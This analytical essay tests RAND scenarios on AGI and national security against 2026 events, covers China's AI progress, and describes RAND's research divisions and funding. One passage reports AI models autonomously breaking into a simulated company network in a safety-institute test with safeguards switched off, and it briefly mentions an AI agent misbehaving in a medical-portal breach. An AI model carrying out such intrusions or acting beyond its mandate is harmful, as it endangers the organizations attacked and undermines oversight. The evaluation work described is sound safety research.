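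This exposes a weakness in the eight scenarios, which were cowritten by Gregory Smith, who also worked on the exercises. Pavel and his colleagues define AGI broadly and write that they focus on its effects, not its definition. But two officials could read the same scenario, picture different technologies and reach opposite conclusions about how urgently to act. Exercises can reveal such a disagreement before a crisis, while the written scenarios cover a wider range of futures.

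### Does AI favor the attacker?

Pavel and colleagues make different assumptions about attack and defense in their two best futures for the United States. In the coalition of democracies, AGI helps attack and defense about equally, so it can spread among allies without upsetting the military balance. In the New '90s, AI is much better at finding security flaws than at fixing them, and Washington takes control of development to keep the technology from spreading.

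A British test published on December 1, 2026 is a signpost for the second assumption. Two OpenAI models, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, broke into a simulated company network called Zero Energy in every completed run, without human help, according to the AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026). This was the institute's hardest test network, and its builders had not deliberately left a way in. An earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, failed every time. No model had beaten even the institute's simulation of a small, weakly defended network until April. GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took a little over five hours and cost about $50 in computing, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026).

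The test shows how quickly attack has improved, but not whether it has overtaken defense, because nobody was defending the network. The institute had also switched off the models' safeguards, and a setup error gave the models a head start. Someone using the public version against a company with an alert security team would have a harder time.

Martin (2026) reports in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* that Dave Chismon, a senior official at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), argued in September that AI suits attackers better than defenders. An attacker's AI gets immediate feedback on whether a break-in worked, and a failed attempt does the attacker little harm. A defender's AI has no clear measure of success and works on systems people are using, so a bad repair can shut down the business it was meant to protect. A person therefore has to approve each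 step, which slows the defense.

AI has nevertheless made flaws easier to fix. In early November the NCSC's chief executive said that large technology companies were repairing hundreds of flaws in a single update (Martin, 2026, *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*). Officials had not yet seen attackers exploit flaws at a matching rate. Three weeks later the agency reported "a marked rise" since September in attacks that used AI, though none exploited a new kind of weakness (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*).

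AI does seem to favor attackers for now, though for a different reason than in the New '90s. Software makers can find and repair flaws quickly, but many organizations have neglected basic security and cannot safely let AI make changes on its own. Better administration could narrow this gap, whereas government control of AI companies would do little to help. The NCSC also blamed the rise partly on "cheap, capable open models," which anyone can download, and on illegal resale of access to other models. An advantage for attackers combined with widely available models looks more like the Wild Frontier than the New '90s.

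### Does an incident lead to a treaty?

The treaty in the Corked Bottle follows an accident, such as a large malfunction that damages critical infrastructure. On November 30, 2026, British Prime Minister Andy Burnham called for what sounds like a similar agreement, a "Manchester Compact" among the members of the G20, which Britain will chair in 2027.

The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) sets out four commitments:

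- People can tell when AI is going wrong and can step in.
- Developers are open about risks and report incidents quickly.
- Independent experts can check how developers manage those risks.
- AI serves the public good and stays out of the hands of bad actors.

Burnham made the proposal about a week after a cyberattack on the Department for Work and Pensions, which pays British benefits and pensions. He suspected from the attack's speed and nature that the attackers had used AI, though investigators had not finished their work. The timing could suggest the start of the Corked Bottle, in which a treaty follows an incident.

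But the attack did not cause the proposal. Burnham had been seeking a global AI agreement since at least September, according to *Andy Burnham seeks global AI deal via UK G20 presidency* (Stanciuc, 2026). The stated reason was the prospect of AI that improves itself without human direction. Burnham's office cited the attack to justify security measures at home, including a review of every department's defenses and a bill requiring essential services to report serious attacks within 24 hours. The June breach of the Australian Medicare portal, in which an AI agent did misbehave, also led mainly to plans for national regulation.

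The compact is also much weaker than the treaty in the scenario. None of its four commitments limits how powerful an AI system may become or mentions inspecting data centers. It is only a proposal, and Britain has decided to pursue it before passing a dedicated AI law of its own, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026). That order is risky if the experts Pavel and colleagues interviewed were right to doubt that rival powers would agree on global rules.

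The assumption behind the Corked Bottle has not really been tested yet, because neither incident did nearly as much damage as the report describes. The events of 2026 do suggest that fear of what AI might do can lead a government to start negotiations before a disaster, and that smaller incidents push governments to improve their defenses at home. The 2027 talks will provide clearer evidence. The Corked Bottle will become much more plausible if the United States and China accept limits on training powerful models and let outsiders verify compliance. An agreement only to report incidents and share test results would leave both countries free to race.

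## China, AI security and Pavel's years leading RAND's defense research

Pavel wrote both RAND papers with coauthors, so readers can't tell which arguments were his. He made three public appearances without them between 2022 and 2025, but the appearances show more about what he was working on than what he concluded.

### Taiwan, stolen models and the Arctic

In *Tensions Over Taiwan*, an online lecture on August 4, 2022, Pavel discussed the dispute among China, Taiwan and the United States, and particularly Taiwan's leading place in the technology industry. China began live-fire exercises around the island that day in response to a visit by Nancy Pelosi, then speaker of the US House of Representatives. The organizers' description of the lecture does not mention AI, but a war over Taiwan could cut off the supply of advanced chips that AI companies depend on. Pavel and his coauthors included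 a Chinese threat to Taiwan in one of their 2025 scenarios.

On July 18, 2024, Pavel gave the introductory remarks at RAND's *AI Security*, a public event in Washington about protecting large language models, mainly from theft of their weights, or trained parameters. Richard Danzig, a former secretary of the Navy, gave the keynote, and the panelists came from Google DeepMind, the National Security Agency, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and RAND. In its invitation, RAND said AI models might soon be critical to national security, both as an advantage over rivals and as a danger in the wrong hands.

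Guarding weights is a form of denial, and Pavel and his colleagues had written eight months earlier that denial alone would not work. The two positions are compatible if guarding weights is meant only to buy time for resilience. But Pavel just opened the event, and the invitation came from RAND, so the event is weak evidence of his own view.

His third appearance, near the end of his time in charge, was an interview titled *From AI to the Arctic, Understanding the Future of Security*. RAND published it on December 19, 2025, according to Think Tank Alert (2025), a site that lists new think tank publications. The title matches the range of his division's work, which included two studies of the central Arctic Ocean.

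Pavel's articles from 2021 and 2022 give a fuller account of his views on technology and China, but he also wrote those with coauthors.

### Has China invented anything major?

The experts consulted for the 2023 paper by Pavel and colleagues agreed that China was highly unlikely to produce a major new advance in AI, because the United States was better at empowering private companies to innovate. Pavel and colleagues added that China was unlikely to catch up with or overtake the United States in producing breakthroughs, but might do better at putting existing AI to use.

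The first serious test came in January 2025, when the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, an open-weight model (one that anyone can download and run). R1 reasons step by step before answering. On mathematics and coding tests, it came close to OpenAI's o1, which OpenAI had previewed four months earlier.

On one reading, this is what the experts expected. OpenAI had already shown that a model could improve its answers by reasoning at length, and DeepSeek followed. In late 2026 the strongest models still came from American companies, and some Chinese developers were training their models on the answers of American ones. Moonshot expected long delays if it lost access to chips abroad. On that reading, China's AI industry was refining technology produced elsewhere, which is the strength Pavel and colleagues credited to China.

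But OpenAI had kept its training method secret, so DeepSeek had to find one that worked. It trained an experimental version, R1-Zero, by rewarding correct answers, without first giving it worked examples of reasoning, and then published the method for others to use. DeepSeek also put the computing cost of the final training run for V3, the model R1 was built on, at about $5.6 million. That figure excludes the cost of earlier research and failed experiments, but it shows how much DeepSeek had saved through better engineering. By late 2026 the best open-weight models were Chinese, and Z.AI had said that a new design let its GLM-5.4 match models several times its size.

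The paper does not define "major new advance," so whether the prediction failed depends on what the phrase covers. If it means a system clearly ahead of every American one, the prediction has held for three years. If it includes a new training method or a large fall in cost, DeepSeek probably produced one within fifteen months. The second definition is more useful to a strategist, because a cheaper way to build a nearly equivalent system can change who has access to one.

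The experts' prediction has held up better than their explanation, which was that American private enterprise would keep the United States ahead. DeepSeek is also a private company, and it grew out of a hedge fund. In the paper's "Chinese surprise" scenario, the breakthrough came from Huawei, Baidu and a Beijing research institute with heavy government funding. Anyone watching only those organizations would have missed DeepSeek, whose success surprised Washington.

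The size of the gap also matters more than the ranking. A country a few months behind has nearly caught up, even if it never takes the lead. Whether a few months would be decisive depends on how fast AI is improving and what the leading country does with the time. By 2025 Pavel and his coauthors were taking a stronger China seriously, with one scenario in which it draws level (Cold War 2) and another in which it leads (Authoritarian Advantage). They chose scenarios for their impact, so this does not show that they had changed their estimate. Jim Mitre, who then led RAND's Global and Emerging Risks division (GER), told legislators that the government should have plans ready in case China got ahead. In *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems*, Mitre (2025) listed this and a loss of control over AI as contingencies to prepare for.

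### Has China put AI to better use?

Pavel and colleagues expected China to do well at adopting AI because it had a record of improving technology that others invented, and because the Communist Party preferred uses of AI that served its aims for society. They thought China might therefore be more successful at building AI into its workflows and weapons, while the United States fell behind in "end-to-end systems integration," which means connecting a model to everything around it. An AI system that finds a target in a satellite image is of little use to an army if the image arrives late or the result cannot reach the unit that would fire.

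The idea builds on a view Pavel held before he joined RAND. In 2022 he and Christian Trotti wrote that how China combined its technologies would matter more than any one of them.

Some evidence supports this. In August 2025 China's State Council set a target of more than 70 percent adoption for AI agents and smart devices by 2027. China also has an enormous base of factories to automate. The International Federation of Robotics counted about 295,000 industrial robots installed there in 2024, more than half the world's total for the year. Neither fact settles the matter, because a target shows only what Beijing wants, and many factory robots repeat a fixed movement with little or no AI.

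The popularity of Chinese open-weight models is even less direct evidence. When companies in Europe or the United States run these models, they spread Chinese technology but do not increase adoption within China. This use may even help the United States with integration, if American companies automate work they could not otherwise afford to automate.

The chip shortage that slows Chinese AI developers could also slow their customers, because running AI across an economy takes chips too. The armed forces may find AI harder to use than factories do. RAND's *All Publications* list for Pavel's old division includes "The Chinese Military Is Built for Politics, Not Fighting Wars." If that is right, China's commanders might buy AI weapons quickly but still be slow to give officers the freedom to use them well.

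The adoption claim is plausible but much less well tested than the claim about invention. Better evidence would compare how much AI has raised output in similar Chinese and American firms, or how quickly each military moves a new system from trials into ordinary units. The distinction between inventing AI and adopting it has held up well. A country can lead on every benchmark and still gain less power from AI than a rival that uses it better. According to RAND's *AI and Global Power* (2026), Michael Mazarr, another RAND researcher, has argued that success in the AI era depends on managing AI's effects on society as well as on a technological edge.

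### The National Security Research Division

From 2022, Pavel's main job at RAND was running a large research division, NSRD, rather than writing about AI. NSRD operates the National Defense Research Institute, a federally funded research and development center, meaning the government pays for its long-term research but does not run it. The Pentagon, which the government now calls the Department of War, sponsors the institute. According to the biography published with Pavel's Taiwan lecture, the institute worked for the defense secretary's office, the Joint Staff, the combatant commands, the Navy, the Marine Corps, the defense agencies and defense intelligence.

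Most of this work has little to do with AI. NSRD studies military pay, security clearances, ship repair and nuclear deterrence, among much else. The AI studies that appeared in 2025, during Pavel's last year in charge, include:

- two on how the Pentagon should acquire generative AI for influence activities
- a database of China's AI exports
- *Making Sense of the AI Revolution*
- *The Battle for Brilliant Minds*, which runs from the nuclear age to AI

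In the 2023 paper, Pavel and colleagues warned that authoritarian governments and criminals would use AI to manipulate public opinion. NSRD was meanwhile advising the Pentagon on buying AI for its own influence activities. These positions don't contradict each other, since a government can worry about others using a tool and still want to use it, but the paper discusses manipulation only as something others do.

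None of these studies can be taken as Pavel's opinion. In ChinaTalk's *Matheny on RAND’s Legacy and Future*, RAND president Jason Matheny said that most researchers pick their own projects and form their own teams, with little direction from above, and that someone who leads one project may work under a colleague on the next. He said the paying client owns the question and RAND owns the results. A division director can recruit people and encourage work on a subject, but does not decide what they find.

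Matheny also recalled asking Andrew Marshall, a celebrated strategist who had worked at RAND in its early years, which of its methods had mattered most. Marshall chose wargames, because they made officials notice that they had been relying on unrealistic assumptions. Pavel's 2025 scenarios have the same purpose, but a wargame also requires players to make decisions and deal with the results for the rest of the game.

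RAND's *A 'Perfect Storm' of Security Risks* (2026) reports that NSRD has run a series of wargames about a long crisis inside the United States while its forces are fighting overseas. The games raised questions about legal authority and about who should get scarce resources first. Pavel and colleagues left these questions out when they recommended resilience in 2023. It is much easier to agree that a country should recover quickly from an attack than to agree on whether the last repair crew goes to a military base or a hospital.

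### RAND's other AI researchers

Much of RAND's work on advanced AI came from GER, including the 2025 report on which Pavel was lead author. RAND lists several research centers within GER, including one on the geopolitics of AGI, led by Joel Predd, and one on China. In October 2025, RAND merged two others, on technology policy and biological threats, into the Center on AI, Security, and Technology.

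The divisions share staff. Before Mitre became RAND's chief research officer in January 2026, he had led GER and directed a program on international security and defense policy inside NSRD (RAND, 2026). It was therefore not unusual for the head of NSRD to write a report for GER, but it means the report's cover doesn't reliably show which part of RAND, if any, endorses its argument.

GER researchers Zachary Burdette, Karl Mueller, Mitre and Lily Hoak examined six ways AI could start a major war, according to a RAND newsletter. One is preventive war, in which a country attacks because it fears that a rival is about to become much stronger. This is how the war starts in Pavel's Mushroom Cloud Computing scenario. Burdette and his colleagues thought none of the six was likely to cause a major war directly, because leaders usually try to manage crises and nuclear weapons discourage attacks.

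Pavel and his coauthors gave no probability for their scenario, so both accounts can be right. Burdette and his colleagues judge how likely it is, which a planner needs to know. But they reason from how leaders have behaved in the past, and Mushroom Cloud Computing describes the fear of a permanent defeat, which no past technology threatened. That makes history a less reliable guide, though nuclear deterrence would still give Chinese leaders a strong reason to hold back.

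GER's biological research gives more support to the 2023 paper. A RAND team and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, looked at more than 1,100 publicly available AI tools for biology from 76 countries. They examined 57 of the most capable in detail and put 13 in the highest category of concern. Many of the riskiest were fully open source, so it would be too late to deny access to them.

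Another team considered what a country could do before it had a vaccine. One of its cases was a "silent" pathogen, similar to the virus that evades detection in the 2023 paper, that spreads widely before anyone has symptoms. The team recommended air cleaning systems, detection networks that can find germs not specified in advance, and stockpiles of respirators. These measures would work whether the pathogen came from a terrorist using AI, a laboratory accident or nature. For a third kind of pathogen, which persists in the environment, the team could recommend only more research into safe buildings where people might live for long periods.

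### Who pays for RAND's work on AI

In December 2023 Politico reported that RAND had played a key part in drafting President Biden's October executive order on AI. RAND's contributions included requirements that developers of the most powerful models report to the government. Politico also reported that RAND had received more than $15 million that year from Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker long concerned with catastrophic risks from AI and financed mainly by Facebook cofounder Dustin Moskovitz. Critics thought a wealthy donor's priorities were influencing government policy through a respected research organization.

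In June of that year, before the report appeared, Matheny told ChinaTalk that RAND did not take direction on what its analyses should conclude. About a third of the time, he said, RAND could persuade a client to ask a better question. Foundations and some unusually ambitious government projects gave it more freedom to choose its subjects than ordinary contracts did.

This answers the charge that donors buy conclusions, but donors can still influence research more subtly by choosing which subjects to fund. Money for research on catastrophic AI will produce more of it, even if every researcher is honest, and officials may come to think the subject more important because so many reports discuss it. Government money has the same effect, since the Pentagon pays for studies of the problems its officials worry about.

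Among Pavel's work, the concern applies most clearly to the 2025 report, which RAND funded from donations and operating income. The funding does not show that any argument in the report is wrong, but it is a reason to check the starting assumption that AGI is possible and would transform the world, because a funder who already believed this would have no reason to question it. The 2023 paper is also some evidence against the idea that donors dictated RAND's views. Four days after Biden signed the order, Pavel and colleagues wrote that regulation could not contain AI.

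### After Pavel

Anu Narayanan took over NSRD in February 2026 after two years as its associate director. RAND's announcement of her permanent appointment in May does not mention Pavel, his next post or the reason for the change.

Narayanan is an engineer who specializes in risk and has studied power grid cybersecurity, military base protection and disaster recovery. Unlike Pavel, who came to resilience through grand strategy, she has spent much of her career on the systems that would have to survive an attack. In November 2026 she described the American homeland as "part of the battlespace" and said China was competing with the United States in every dimension, including technology.

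NSRD has continued to publish on AI since Pavel's last months there. Its newer publications include a guide to AI security, a study of the difficulties US agencies face in controlling AI exports, and a research agenda on what AI means for defense against chemical, biological and nuclear weapons.
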